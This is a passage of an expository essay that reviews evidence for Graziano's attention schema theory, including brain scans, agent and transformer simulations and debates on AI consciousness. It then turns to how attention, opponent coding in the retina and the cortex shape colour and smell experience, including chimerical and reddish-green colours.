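Graziano's group has also looked for the attention schema in the brain. In *Cortical networks involved in visual awareness independent of visual attention* (2016), Webb and colleagues scanned people during a task in which a stimulus drew about the same amount of attention whether or not they were aware of it. Things that people see usually receive more attention than things they miss, which makes the effects of awareness and attention hard to separate. Because attention was about equal in this task, any difference in brain activity should reflect awareness.

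Wilterson and colleagues cite this study as one of several that link reported awareness to the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet towards the back of each side of the brain. They also cite work by Kelly and others in the group, who found that networks involved in understanding other minds become active when people judge what somebody else is aware of or attending to. Some of these regions overlap with those linked to a person's own awareness. This overlap is what one would expect if the brain used the same mechanisms to model other people's attention and its own. Arvid Guterstam, another member of the group, has also studied how people model the attention of others.

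People clearly have some model of attention. In an experiment by Ziman and colleagues, participants watched a spotlight move over a picture. Without any feedback, they could tell better than chance whether it followed the path of a real person's gaze or visited the same points in a scrambled order. They must already have had some information about how attention normally moves.

The evidence about brain location is harder to interpret. Other researchers have linked the temporoparietal junction to the control of attention, to thinking about other people's minds, and to neglect, a disorder in which patients ignore one side of space. Wilterson and colleagues describe the area as a hub of many overlapping networks and a topic of controversy, and they think attention schema theory makes sense of the overlap. But because the region is involved in so many processes, we can't tell from activity there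 which one is occurring. The activity could reflect a model of attention, a shift of attention that the behavioural task failed to measure, or two unrelated but neighbouring groups of neurons.

Another problem is that a person who sees a stimulus also prepares to report it, and a scanner may pick up that preparation. Mudrik and colleagues point out that when researchers stop asking for reports, much of the prefrontal activity that seemed to accompany awareness disappears, though some usually remains. The same could happen in the temporoparietal junction. Even Wilterson and colleagues say that locating the theory's proposed mechanisms in the brain is arguably not the most direct way to test it, and they put more weight on the behavioural experiments.

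### Catching a ball

Computer simulations can test whether a model of attention is useful, though they can't show whether the brain has one. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (Piefke, Doerig and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation that Wilterson and Graziano published in 2021. An artificial agent learned by trial and error to catch a ball, shown as a single black pixel, as it fell down a grid. At every step, each of the other pixels had a 50% chance of turning black too, so the agent could easily lose track of the ball. The agent had a movable attention window, a small area free of noise, and had to keep the ball inside it while moving a paddle to the right place.

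In one version, the agent also received a map showing where its attention window was. Wilterson and Graziano treated this map as an attention schema. The agent learned to control its attention only when it had the map. This result is clear but unsurprising, because the map gave the agent exactly the information the task required.

Piefke and colleagues asked whether an agent would develop a schema by itself. They gave their agent a second grid containing a black square that it could move freely. The square had no effect on the ball, the paddle or the attention window. The table shows the average rewards after training at the same level of noise.

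| Version of the agent | Tracking the ball (maximum 4) | Catching the ball (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Free to use the square as it liked | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square built to copy the attention window | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Square moved at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Trained without a square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The free agent had learned to use the square as a rough record of its attention. A separate network could work out the attention window's position 60% of the time from what the agent saw, and 81% of the time when it also had the square. The square did not follow the window exactly, yet the agent did as well as one with a perfect copy. This result supports Graziano's claim that a useful model of attention can be sketchy, without assuming that claim in advance.

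The square was most useful when the noise was moderate. With no noise, the agent could do without it, and when every pixel outside the window was black, the window's position was obvious from the input. An attention schema therefore seems useful when an agent can't tell from its input where it is attending.

The researchers gave the agent a lot of help. The square was the same size as the attention window, started each trial in the same place and could make the same three moves. An agent that built such a record from ordinary memory would be more impressive. The agent also has no way to describe its attention, so the simulation covers the control of attention but not the part of the theory about what people believe and say.

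### Agents that work together

Graziano also thinks that an attention schema helps with understanding others, and two groups have tested this on artificial agents that cooperate. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) compared five designs in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*. One had attention but no separate network to control it. In three others, such a network came before, after or alongside attention. The fifth, which was the closest to Graziano's theory, had a network that learned to predict the agent's own attention and could also switch parts of that attention off.

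The agents played one game in which they had to avoid ghosts and another in which they cleaned a maze together. The fifth design did best in both. Liu and colleagues call its advantage marginal and their results preliminary, and the comparison in the ghost game used ten training runs. They also tried several variants of the fifth design. One of the two best used the predicted attention instead of the real attention to choose actions, so the results don't single out the arrangement that Graziano proposes.

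In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) adapted this fifth design to a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. Each network first learned to sort pictures, for example into golf balls and garbage trucks. Those with an attention schema also learned to predict their own attention, which counted for only 5% of their training goal. The researchers then recorded the attention of one network, the sender, and trained another, the receiver, to tell real recordings from scrambled ones.

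The receiver scored 81% when both networks had a schema, 71% when only the sender had one, 55% when only the receiver had one, and 53% when neither did. Guessing would give 50%. The schema made no significant difference to how well the networks sorted pictures, so the improvement wasn't just an effect of having a more complex network.

In a second task, two networks took turns colouring in a picture, each choosing its pixels without knowing what the other would choose on that turn. They shared a reward:

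reward = (0.5 × newly coloured pixels) / (1 + 1.7 × pixels chosen by both)

Ten newly coloured pixels were worth 5 points if the two networks did not overlap, but only about 1.9 if they overlapped on a single pixel. Pairs earned an average of 2.04 points when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when only one did, and 1.76 when neither did.

In the simulation, having a schema mainly made a network easier for others to predict, whereas the story of Abel and Bill would suggest that a schema mainly helps its owner to predict others. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels, apparently because it could predict its partner, while the one with a schema went on choosing only a few. Farrell and colleagues connect this result with earlier work in which networks that learned to predict their own inner activity also became simpler and more regular.

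An even more ordinary explanation for the improvement may be that the schema makes the network's attention sparser. Part of the schema design switches off some of the attention, and the researchers recorded the attention after this step. A sparse pattern could be easier to tell from a scrambled version of itself whether or not the network had learned to predict anything. Testing a network with the switching but without the self-prediction would show how much each contributes to the improvement.

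Farrell and colleagues stress that attention works very differently in a transformer and in the brain, but they argue that the principle is the same, since both select some information to have more influence on what happens next. This shared principle is enough to make the simulations relevant to whether a model of attention is useful. Evidence on whether evolution gave people such a model has to come from the experiments with people.

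### Red and green in these tests

The experiments and simulations make it plausible that the brain models its own attention. They provide very little evidence about colour, although several of them used it. Kentridge and colleagues measured whether the colour of a disc matched that of a ring, and exchanging every red and green would not have changed the logic of their experiment. In the rule-learning task, red only made a ring visible among black ones. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, the ghosts that the agents had to avoid were red dots and the trees were green dots, but swapping these colours before training would have left the agents with the same problem to solve.

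We should expect this if the attention schema is the same for every colour, so even if the theory passed every test like these, that would not explain why an apple looks red and not green.

### The theory and AI consciousness

Researchers also use attention schema theory when they assess whether AI systems could be conscious. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) treat a model of attention that feeds back on attention as one feature that would count in favour of consciousness. Judging by the design of transformers, they find that current language models have attention but no such model of it. They soften their overall verdict because studies of the models' internal workings have found more self-monitoring and more competition between representations than the design suggests. Their estimates of the probability that current language models are conscious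 range from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the assumptions used, and they present this range as a measure of how much the assumptions matter. Anil Seth, one of the co-authors, takes a firmer position in a 2026 article in *Nature* with Ned Block and Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory. They argue that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should assume by default that it is not. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) objects that they define intelligence as performing functions of any kind, so anything a machine can do counts as intelligence and never as evidence of consciousness. Under that definition, a working attention schema would also count only as intelligence. Graziano would say that a machine that had an attention schema, and claimed to be conscious because of it, was in much the same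 position as a person. Mudrik and colleagues would say that it met at most one of their two conditions for consciousness, the one about access.

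## What attention does to colours and smells

Most tests of the attention schema use colour only as a tool for measuring attention. In other experiments, researchers vary attention and ask whether people experience a colour or smell at all, how strong it seems, and which one it seems to be. If attention strongly affected which colour or smell people experience, a model of attention might help to explain why an apple looks red and not green.

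### Missing a gorilla

*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on inattentional blindness. Viewers watched a 75-second video in which three players in white shirts and three in black passed basketballs, and each viewer silently counted one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, either a woman in a gorilla suit or a tall woman with an umbrella walked through the game for five seconds. Afterwards, viewers answered four increasingly specific questions, ending with whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen.

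Of 192 viewers, 46% did not notice the woman in the video. In half the videos the figures were transparent and seemed to pass through one another, but 33% of viewers missed her even in the ordinary-looking videos. A harder counting task raised the overall share who missed her from 36% to 55%.

The gorilla was black, and 58% of people counting the black team's passes noticed it, compared with 27% of those counting the white team's. The woman with the umbrella wore pale colours that matched neither team, and which team people watched hardly affected whether they noticed her. Perhaps attending to black shirts makes other black things easier to notice, or perhaps ignoring black shirts makes them harder to notice. Either way, colour affected what people noticed, but this doesn't show how attention affects the colours they see.

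Graziano's use of such experiments relies on people's answers, but a person who answers "no" may only be unsure, or afraid of seeming to have neglected the task. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested this on more than 25,000 people, each of whom saw a single critical trial. Ian Phillips, who defended Block's distinction, is one of the authors. They also asked people who had seen nothing unexpected whether they had noticed anything, which let them separate two measures:

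d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that people are only guessing, and a c above 0 means that they lean towards "no". In the largest experiment, an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced. Of those shown the shape, 71% said they had noticed something, as did 7% of those not shown it. This gives a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0.45, so people did lean towards "no".

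The researchers then asked what colour the shape was. The 2,339 people who had denied noticing it did better than chance as a group, but their d′ was only 0.12, equivalent to about 52% correct for someone with no preference for either answer. In a smaller experiment with a red or blue line that appeared for a fifth of a second, d′ was 0.38, equivalent to about 58% correct.

Given these results, answering "no" is poor evidence that a person saw nothing at all. Nartker and colleagues think the results are consistent with people being faintly aware of what they deny noticing. The results are also consistent with the brain registering a colour that the person doesn't experience, as it seems to do with masked discs and in blindsight. They count most against theories that make attention strictly necessary for awareness. Graziano claims only that awareness follows attention closely, with occasional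 exceptions.

Newer evidence for a close link doesn't depend on surprising people. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira and Fleming (2026) used virtual mazes and found that spatial attention controls which parts people become aware of and use to plan a route.

### Colour missing from the edge of vision

Most people would say they see colour all the way to the edge of their view. Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested this with virtual-reality headsets that tracked people's eyes. Participants were asked only to explore 360-degree videos of real places, such as a symphony rehearsal. The first four videos were normal. Seven seconds into the fifth, colour began to drain from everything except an area around the person's gaze, which moved with their eyes. The rest of the scene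 took five seconds to turn grey and stayed grey for another eight.

Colour was complete only within 4 degrees of the gaze point and faded from there to nothing at an outer limit. One degree is about a centimetre at arm's length. The researchers tried four outer limits, with 40 people for each.

| Distance from gaze at which all colour was gone | People who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
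| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

When the coloured area was smallest, less than 5% of a normal field of view would have had any colour, and almost a third of people still didn't notice. The researchers counted people as unaware only if they answered "no" to every question, including one about the colours, and confirmed that they hadn't noticed after being shown the change. When the researchers switched the colour at the edges off and on, every participant could see the difference, and they were astonished to have missed it, so the limits of the eye can't explain the result.

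In a second experiment, 20 people who had already taken part searched for the loss of colour. They detected it about half the time when the grey began roughly 37.5 degrees from their gaze, near the edge of the display, at 45 degrees. Attention probably accounts for much of this improvement, although these people also knew what to expect.

It is less clear what people experienced when they failed to notice. Suppose a blue tea towel at the edge of the woman's view turns grey while she looks at her apple. Her brain might fill in the towel's old colour, so she still experiences blue. She might experience grey without remarking on it. Or her experience of the towel might not include any particular colour. In all three cases, she would say she noticed nothing different. She might also have noticed the change and then forgotten it. Cohen and colleagues think this is unlikely after so striking a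 change, but admit they can't rule it out.

Memory may be part of the answer. In *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) had people study five scenes in virtual reality. Participants later turned their heads towards a view of one of these scenes that had colour only in the middle. A third of those who had just seen the neighbouring part of the scene noticed the missing colour, compared with none of those who had just seen a plain grey image. The researchers describe the difference as significant, but each group had only six people. If each person contributed one final trial, a third means two people. If two of the twelve would have noticed whichever image they saw first, both would be in the first group about 23% of the time by chance. The idea that people expect colours from memory is reasonable, but this experiment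 is too small to test it well.

Removing colour also differs from changing it. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether people would notice if the colours at the edge of their view were reversed. The magazine Discover describes pictures with distorted hues that Cohen made with a colleague, Rubenstein. The two suggest that the brain combines many glances, each with little colour at its edges, into an experience of colour everywhere. Yet even if nobody noticed red tea towels turning green, this would show that people weren't keeping track of the towels' hue, not that inattention makes red look green.

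### Vividness and hue

To test whether attention changes how a colour looks, psychologists draw a person's attention towards one of two patches and ask her to compare them. *Color vision in ADHD*, by Kim, Al-Haj and colleagues, describes a version of this task. The participant looks at the centre of a screen, and a cue appears briefly, either to one side or in a neutral form. After 53 milliseconds, two tilted patches appear for 40 milliseconds, too short a time for her to move her eyes to one of them. She then says which way the more colourful patch is tilted.

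The experimenters can vary how saturated, or vivid, one patch is until she picks each patch equally often. If the cue makes no difference, this should happen when the two patches are equally saturated. If the uncued patch has to be more saturated to match the cued one, attention seems to have made the cued patch look more saturated.

In 2006 Stuart Fuller and Marisa Carrasco, who also co-wrote the ADHD study, used this kind of comparison for saturation (vividness) and hue. According to the summary in Herman, Bogadhi and Krauzlis (2015), cueing changed perceived saturation but not hue. Herman and colleagues found only a handful of articles on how attention to a place affects colour, so a lot depends on this one result.

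Critics have a simpler explanation of such findings. A participant who can't tell which patch is more colourful may choose the cued one, producing the same results as if attention had made it look more vivid. Asking about the tilt makes this bias less direct, but she can still report the tilt of the cued patch. In 2008 Schneider and Komlos argued on these grounds that attention biases decisions without changing appearance. They tested contrast, not colour, and the effect of the cue disappeared when they asked whether two patches were the same or different. Two years later, Anton-Erxleben, Abrams and Carrasco found an effect with both kinds of question and argued that the same-or-different question had weaknesses of its own.

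Fuller and Carrasco found no effect of attention on hue. This is some evidence that people did not simply prefer the cued patch, since one might expect such a preference to affect hue judgements as well. But a bias could still affect only judgements of colourfulness, because a patch that stands out is a natural choice for "more colourful" and not an obvious choice for "bluer".

The cue in these experiments draws attention to a place. People can also attend to a colour wherever it is, as when they search a bowl of red apples for an orange. This sort of attention does seem to affect hue. In *Feature-based attention warps the perception of visual features*, Chapman, Chunharas and Störmer (2023) had people search for one colour among others and then judge how it looked. Participants saw it as less like the distracting colour than it was, so an orange sought among reds would look slightly yellower.

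In the proposed mechanism, each neuron responds best to a particular hue. Neurons tuned to the target's orange also respond quite well to red. Neurons tuned to a yellower orange respond a little less to the target but much less to red, so they distinguish the two colours better. If attention boosts these neurons, they contribute more to the brain's estimate of the hue and shift it towards yellow. Decision bias could be a problem here too, but the claim that attention never changes hue now looks too strong.

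### Where the hue would have to come from

These experiments varied attention rather than the attention schema itself, but according to Graziano's theory the schema usually follows attention. Varying attention can therefore still test whether the schema could supply the redness of an apple. The schema describes features of attention such as its intensity and width, which change depending on whether the woman glances at the apple, studies it for bruises, or has her eye caught by it as it rolls off the table. The apple might look somewhat more vivid in one case than in another, but it looks red each time, so its hue doesn't depend on those parts of the schema.

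The attention schema also has to represent what a person is attending to. Graziano says that attention can be directed to abstract features such as colour, so the schema could represent her as attending to red. But something in the schema would then have to stand for red rather than green, and the schema could get this information only from the visual system.

The shift that Chapman and colleagues found doesn't change this. Which way the orange moves depends on the colour of the distractors, and a model that represents only how strongly someone is attending doesn't contain that information. Predicting the shift requires knowing how the visual system arranges hues. Attention adjusts a colour that the visual system already represents, somewhat as a change of lighting adjusts the apparent colour of a wall.

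Vividness is a better candidate for a quality that attention adds to experience. But the obvious explanation is that attention itself strengthens the colour signals, whether or not the brain models attention. To separate the effect of attention from that of the schema, researchers would have to change a person's schema without changing her attention, then ask how vivid the colour looks. They can't just use colours she attends to without awareness, because she couldn't report how vivid those look.

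### Coffee in the background

People can miss a smell when their attention is elsewhere, just as people counting basketball passes can miss a gorilla. In *What smell?*, Forster and Spence (2018) gave people either an easy or a demanding visual search in a room that smelled of coffee. In the group with the demanding search, 42.5% fewer people reported noticing the smell.

In Forster and Spence's last experiment, most participants turned their attention to the smell of coffee too late to notice it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Does concentration blunt our sense of smell*, 30% of participants reported the coffee. The University of Sussex's *Distracted people can be 'smell blind'* adds that 65% couldn't detect it after the task had ended, while they were still in the room. All of them smelled it when they left and came back. Forster's explanation is habituation, the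 fading of a response to something that stays the same. People got used to the coffee while they were busy, so there was little left to notice once they could attend to it. By contrast, people saw the missing colour as soon as somebody pointed it out.

Habituation also makes the result harder to interpret. A participant who says after the task that she smelled nothing may never have experienced the coffee, or may have experienced it for a moment at the start and forgotten. There seems to be no direct replication of the study. In a related study, *Playing Tetris Lets You Rate Odors as Less Intense*, participants rated both food and non-food odours as weaker when the game placed higher demands on them. This resembles the effect on saturation, but people might also just give lower ratings when they are busy.

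People miss smells even when they aren't especially busy. Sela and Sobel (2010), in *Human olfaction*, describe an experiment in which people rated pictures in a room scented with vanilla or lavender. When asked which of their senses the experimenters had manipulated, many said the lighting had changed, and only 3 of 93 mentioned smell. The rate varies widely between studies. In *Forefront Users' Experience Evaluation by Employing Together Virtual Reality and Electroencephalography*, 57% of people exposed to lemon or lavender were unaware of any smell, and 21% named the right one.

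Sela and Sobel argue that an insensitive nose isn't the cause, since people can detect some odours at less than one part per billion. They propose two other reasons. The first is that people attend to sights and sounds largely by attending to their locations, and they can hardly locate smells. When an odour doesn't also irritate the nose, people are only slightly better than chance at telling whether it came from the left or the right. The second is that people sample smells in separate sniffs. The gap between sniffs might hide a change of smell, just as a blank screen between two pictures makes even a large change hard to spot. Menzel, Hummel and colleagues (2019), in *Olfactory change detection*, later found that only 18% of people reliably detected changes of odour. This fits the proposal, but it doesn't show that the gaps between sniffs are the cause.

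People can attend to smell as a whole. For instance, they judge the strength of odours faster when a cue leads them to expect a smell rather than a sight. Attending to one part of a smell is much harder. Sela and Sobel cite an experiment on odour mixtures in which people who knew which ingredient to look for did no better than people trying to name every ingredient.

People can distinguish many smells, including some whose molecules differ by a single carbon atom, but they have little control over attention among them. This would be odd if a model of attention supplied the differences between smells. It seems more natural to think that the differences come from the olfactory system, though how that system codes odours is a separate question.

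This argument is indirect, because no one seems to have run the hue experiment with smells. Researchers would need to have people smell the same coffee with and without attention, and ask whether it smelled more burnt, for example, or more like chocolate, as well as whether it smelled weaker. They would also have to control what people expected. Sela and Sobel report that people said a cherry drink coloured green tasted of lime or lemon, and that 54 winemaking students described a white wine dyed red in the vocabulary of red wine. Descriptions of a smell can evidently change a great deal while the odour stays the same, so it would take a careful experiment to show whether attention ever causes such a change.

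## Colour circuits and what they predict about experience

If attention changes hue only slightly, the difference between how a red apple and a green one look has to come mostly from the visual system. Vision scientists understand the early stages of colour vision well enough to predict a few colour experiences that no ordinary object could produce.

### Three numbers for every light

Three types of cone cell at the back of the eye absorb the light that an apple reflects. L cones are for long wavelengths, M cones for middle ones and S cones for short ones. Each type responds to a wide range of wavelengths, and the ranges overlap. As *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision* explains, a single cone's response is ambiguous. A dim light that the cone absorbs well can have the same effect as a bright light that it absorbs poorly.

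The response of the L cones is roughly a weighted sum over wavelengths:

L = Σ E(λ) × l(λ)

E(λ) is the energy of the light at wavelength λ, and l(λ) is the sensitivity of L cones to that wavelength. M and S follow the same formula with their own sensitivities. A whole spectrum comes down to three numbers, so two very different spectra can produce the same three, as in this invented example:

| Light | L | M | S |
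|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| Green light | 15 | 40 | 2 |
| Red and green light together | 60 | 55 | 2 |
| Light of a single yellow wavelength | 60 | 55 | 2 |

Someone with ordinary colour vision can't tell the last two lights apart, although the mixture need not contain any yellow wavelengths. Colour screens depend on such matches, which are called metamers. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, trace the technique back to at least 1861, when Maxwell superimposed red, green and blue images to make a full-colour picture.

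Which lights look the same depends on the viewer's eyes. Macpherson (2021), in *Novel Colour Experiences and Their Implications*, describes a study of 24 women who had a fourth type of cone. The women had to pick out a mixture of red and green light from two plain orange lights, which people with three types of cone can't do. Only one woman could do it, and she did it quickly. The others apparently had the extra cones but couldn't use them to tell colours apart.

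### Comparing the cones

Cells in the retina compare the responses of different cones. In Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), the vision scientist John Mollon explains that the retina sends the brain the ratios between cone types, not the level of each. A simple version of this opponent coding uses sums and differences:

lightness = L + M

first colour signal = L − M

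second colour signal = S − (L + M) / 2

Scientists often write the last one as S − (L + M). Halving the sum makes both colour signals zero for a grey that affects all three cone types equally. The next example, again with invented numbers, compares a reddish and a greenish light:

| Light | L | M | S | L + M | L − M | S − (L + M) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 55 | 55 | 55 | 110 | 0 | 0 |
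| Reddish | 60 | 50 | 55 | 110 | +10 | 0 |
| Greenish | 50 | 60 | 55 | 110 | −10 | 0 |
| Reddish and greenish together | 110 | 110 | 110 | 220 | 0 | 0 |

The reddish and greenish lights are equally bright, and only the sign of L − M distinguishes them. If they shine on the same spot, the colour signals cancel and the spot looks colourless. Doubling the brightness of the reddish light doubles L − M to 20 but leaves the ratio of L to M at 1.2, so a system that uses ratios can recognise the same colour in bright and dim light.

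### Why there is a circle of hues and no reddish green

Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, and turquoise looks both bluish and greenish, but people don't ordinarily see a reddish green or a bluish yellow. Opponent coding offers a simple explanation, because the L − M signal can't be positive and negative at the same time. The physiologist Ewald Hering suggested in 1872 that red opposes green and yellow opposes blue, before anyone could record from the neurons involved. Scientific American's *"Impossible" Colors* compares this opposition to the muscles of the arm, which can't bend and straighten the arm at once.

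The two colour signals also explain why hues form a circle. If we plot one signal across a page and the other up it, grey falls in the middle. The direction from grey to a colour gives its hue, and the distance gives roughly how saturated it is:

saturation ≈ √(x² + y²)

where x and y are the two colour signals. Wavelengths themselves form a line, with deep red at one end and violet at the other. Yet violet looks more like red than green does, and purples fill the gap between the two ends although no single wavelength looks purple. The circle comes from the way the visual system compares its cones.

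### Afterimages begin in the cones

Opponent coding is also the textbook explanation of afterimages. Someone who stares at a red patch and then looks at a grey wall sees a patch of a contrasting colour. On this account, the cells that signal red against green respond less to red after prolonged exposure, so a neutral wall shifts their signal towards green.

The fatigue that produces afterimages seems to occur in the cones rather than in opponent cells. Witzel (2025), in *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages*, measured the colours people see in afterimages. In one experiment, ten people, including Witzel, stared at the centre of a coloured ring while a grey disc moved around it. The disc took on the colour of the afterimage, and they adjusted another disc to match it, repeating this for 72 colours. A model in which each cone type loses some of its sensitivity predicted both the strength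 of the afterimages and how far their hues deviated from the exact opponent hue. Its predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.90 for strength and 0.88 for hue deviation. The research summary *Is human color perception complementary or opponent* likewise finds no role for opponent cells in producing afterimages.

Suppose staring at red reduces the response of L cones to 80% and of M cones to 90%, and leaves S cones unaffected. The grey light in the table then gives 44, 49.5 and 55 instead of 55, 55 and 55. L − M becomes −5.5, and the second colour signal becomes about +8. The wall therefore looks bluish green, which matches what people report after staring at red, whereas textbooks describe a plain green. The imbalance begins in the cones, and the comparison between cones still determines which colour it produces.

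### The pure hues are not on the axes

Hering's pairs were of pure colours. Most people can find a yellow that looks neither reddish nor greenish, and vision scientists call it unique yellow. *Colour Constancy Across the Life Span* describes how Jameson and Hurvich measured such hues by having a person cancel the red or green in a light until neither was left. If a neural mechanism signals red against green, its response to unique yellow should then be zero:

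w₁L + w₂M + w₃S = 0

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ describe how much each cone type contributes. If the retina's first colour signal were this mechanism, w₁ would be 1, w₂ would be −1 and w₃ would be 0.

The retina's signals don't match Hering's pairs, however. The "greenish" light in the table would look blue-green to most people, and the "reddish" one pinkish. The second colour signal runs roughly from violet to a greenish yellow, not from blue to yellow. *Multiplicative modulations enhance diversity of hue-selective cells* notes that later studies confirmed this mismatch. According to a researcher whom Macpherson cites, scientists who found cells opposing red to cyan in fish and primates kept calling them "red-green".

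A later stage of the brain could combine the signals with different weights and recover Hering's pairs. But Malkoc, Kay and Webster (2005) found that people's choices of pure hues were poor predictors of their choices of mixed ones. If blue-green is a mixture of a blue response and a green response, someone's choice of the best blue-green should depend on which blue and which green look pure to her. *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex* adds that the pure hues don't stand out more than other colours and that they vary between people and language groups. It raises the possibility that people learn the pure hues' special status.

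So opponent coding completes much of the similarity task by explaining why hues form a circle and why opposite hues don't mix. It is less successful at the simplicity task because the axes of the human retina, like the robot's distances, give no reason to treat red as purer than orange.

### Colours in the cortex

The order of the hues seems to emerge gradually in the cortex. Brouwer and Heeger (2009), in *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, scanned five people while they saw rings in eight colours of equal lightness. Averaged over a whole visual area, the response was about the same for every colour, but each colour produced its own spatial pattern of activity. They trained a program on most of the scans and used it to identify the colours in the rest. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With data from all five people combined, the program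 was right 93% of the time using activity in the primary visual cortex, V1, but only 32% of the time using activity in an area specialised for movement.

The researchers then reduced each pattern to two numbers and plotted it as a point. In two later areas, V4 and VO1, the eight points followed the order of the hue circle, with similar colours next to each other. The points from V1 did not, although the colour could be guessed most accurately from V1. When they simulated neurons that only compare cone signals, the points were arranged much as they were in V1.

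A test with new colours supports the same conclusion. The researchers left one colour out of the training and tested whether a second program, which modelled how neurons respond to hue, could identify it. In V1, the program's accuracy fell from 81% for familiar colours to 45% for new ones, but in V4 it did not fall significantly. This makes sense because similar colours produce similar patterns in V4, which should make a new colour easier to place.

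A scanner measures the combined activity of many thousands of neurons, and researchers disagree about the boundaries of human V4. But *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex* reports a representation of perceptual colour space in the corresponding region in monkeys. It is less clear how the cortex produces this representation. *Multiplicative modulations enhance diversity of hue-selective cells* reports that neurons beyond the early relay stations combine cone signals in increasingly complicated ways. Scientists still don't know which area represents the pure hues.

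The people in the scanner were watching a stream of letters in the centre of the screen for a white K followed by a black one, and weren't supposed to be attending to the rings. The researchers didn't measure how much attention the rings received, but the cortex evidently arranged the colours in order while people were doing the letter task. This fits Graziano's view that the visual model supplies the colour and the attention schema supplies the awareness of it.

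### Churchland's space of sensations

The philosopher Paul Churchland goes much further in *Chimerical colors* (2005), arguing that a colour sensation is identical to a pattern of activity across the opponent neurons in the visual pathways. There are three types of opponent neuron, for light against dark, red against green and blue against yellow, so their activity levels place each sensation at a point in a three-dimensional space. On his view, when the woman sees her apple as red, nothing further has to produce the redness, because her sensation is that pattern of activity.

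Critics of such identities say that scientists have only matched a map of neural activity to a map of experience they already had. Churchland answers with predictions. The colours that light alone can produce fill a spindle-shaped region with white at the top and black at the bottom. Once fatigued, the neurons can also reach points outside it. If sensations are points in the space, people should then have sensations, which he calls chimerical colours, that no surface could give them under ordinary conditions.

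A reader can try this at home with a coloured disc that has a small dot in the middle. Staring for 20 or 30 seconds, as Witzel's participants did in some experiments, should be long enough. The reader then moves her gaze to the second surface and keeps it still.

| Name | Stare at | Then look at | What Churchland predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stygian blue | Yellow | Black | A colour as dark as black, but clearly blue |
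| Self-luminous green | Red | White | A green that seems to glow |
| Hyperbolic orange | Blue-green | The strongest orange available | An orange more vivid than that of any ordinary surface |

It helps if the second surface is larger than the disc, so that she can compare the patch with the ordinary black, white or orange around it. The glowing green is the least surprising of the three, since a coloured light bulb can look that way too.

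Macpherson points out that Hurvich and Jameson had suggested something similar in 1957, so Churchland's predictions weren't entirely new. Witzel's results also mean that Churchland probably has the mechanism wrong, but his prediction of hyperbolic colours may still be right. Suppose that staring at a blue-green disc reduces the response of L cones to 90% of normal and that of M cones to 80%. The reddish light in the table would then produce L and M responses of 54 and 40 instead of 60 and 50. The ratio of L to M rises from 1.2 to 1.35, so if the light was already at the edge of the natural range, the signal moves beyond it. Stygian blue is harder to explain this way, because a black surface sends the cones so little light that a change in their sensitivity makes only a small difference. Witzel tested afterimages on grey, so his experiments don't settle whether something later in the visual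 system also contributes.

The philosopher Riccardo Manzotti denies that hyperbolic red exists. He argues that staring at green produces a magenta afterimage, and that magenta on a red surface is not an extra-vivid red. Macpherson replies that one could stare at cyan instead, which produces a red afterimage. She still thinks more experiments are needed to establish that chimerical colours exist. So far the evidence is mainly people's reports that the colours look extraordinary, without a measurement of how far outside the ordinary range they are.

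### Reddish green after all?

Some experiments suggest that people can see a colour that opponent coding rules out. In 1983 Crane and Piantanida showed people a red stripe next to a green one and used an eye tracker to hold the boundary still on the retina. An image that doesn't move on the retina soon fades, and the brain fills in the area from its surroundings, which here were red on one side and green on the other. Some people saw tiny red and green dots, or islands of one colour in the other. Others saw a single new colour that they called reddish green or couldn't name at all. One of those who couldn't name it was an artist with a large colour vocabulary.

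Hsieh and Tse (2005) suspected that the new colour was an ordinary brown. They had people stare at a similar display without an eye tracker and adjust a patch until it matched what they saw, and a brownish colour matched. However, Billock and colleagues (2001) had used an eye tracker and made the red and green equally bright for each person. Six of their seven observers reported the new colour, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to match it. Macpherson, who reviews these experiments, regards the evidence for reddish green as fairly substantial but agrees that the lack of a matching test matters.

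Looking at paintings is an easier but less controlled way to search for a bluish yellow. Macpherson describes unpublished work by Michael Newall on paintings of evening skies that fade from blue to yellow without seeming to pass through green. Newall suggests checking how far down the blue extends and how far up the yellow extends. If the two overlap, the viewer is seeing a bluish yellow there, although the paint is a pale grey.

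Reddish green would be a problem for Churchland, since no point in his space is both reddish and greenish. Crane and Piantanida suggest that the retina's comparisons limit only colours that come from light, and that the cortex can produce others when it fills in an area. The space of sensations would then need at least one more dimension, which we would have to look for in the cortex. Brouwer and Heeger's results are another reason to look there, because the hues in V1 were not yet in the right order.

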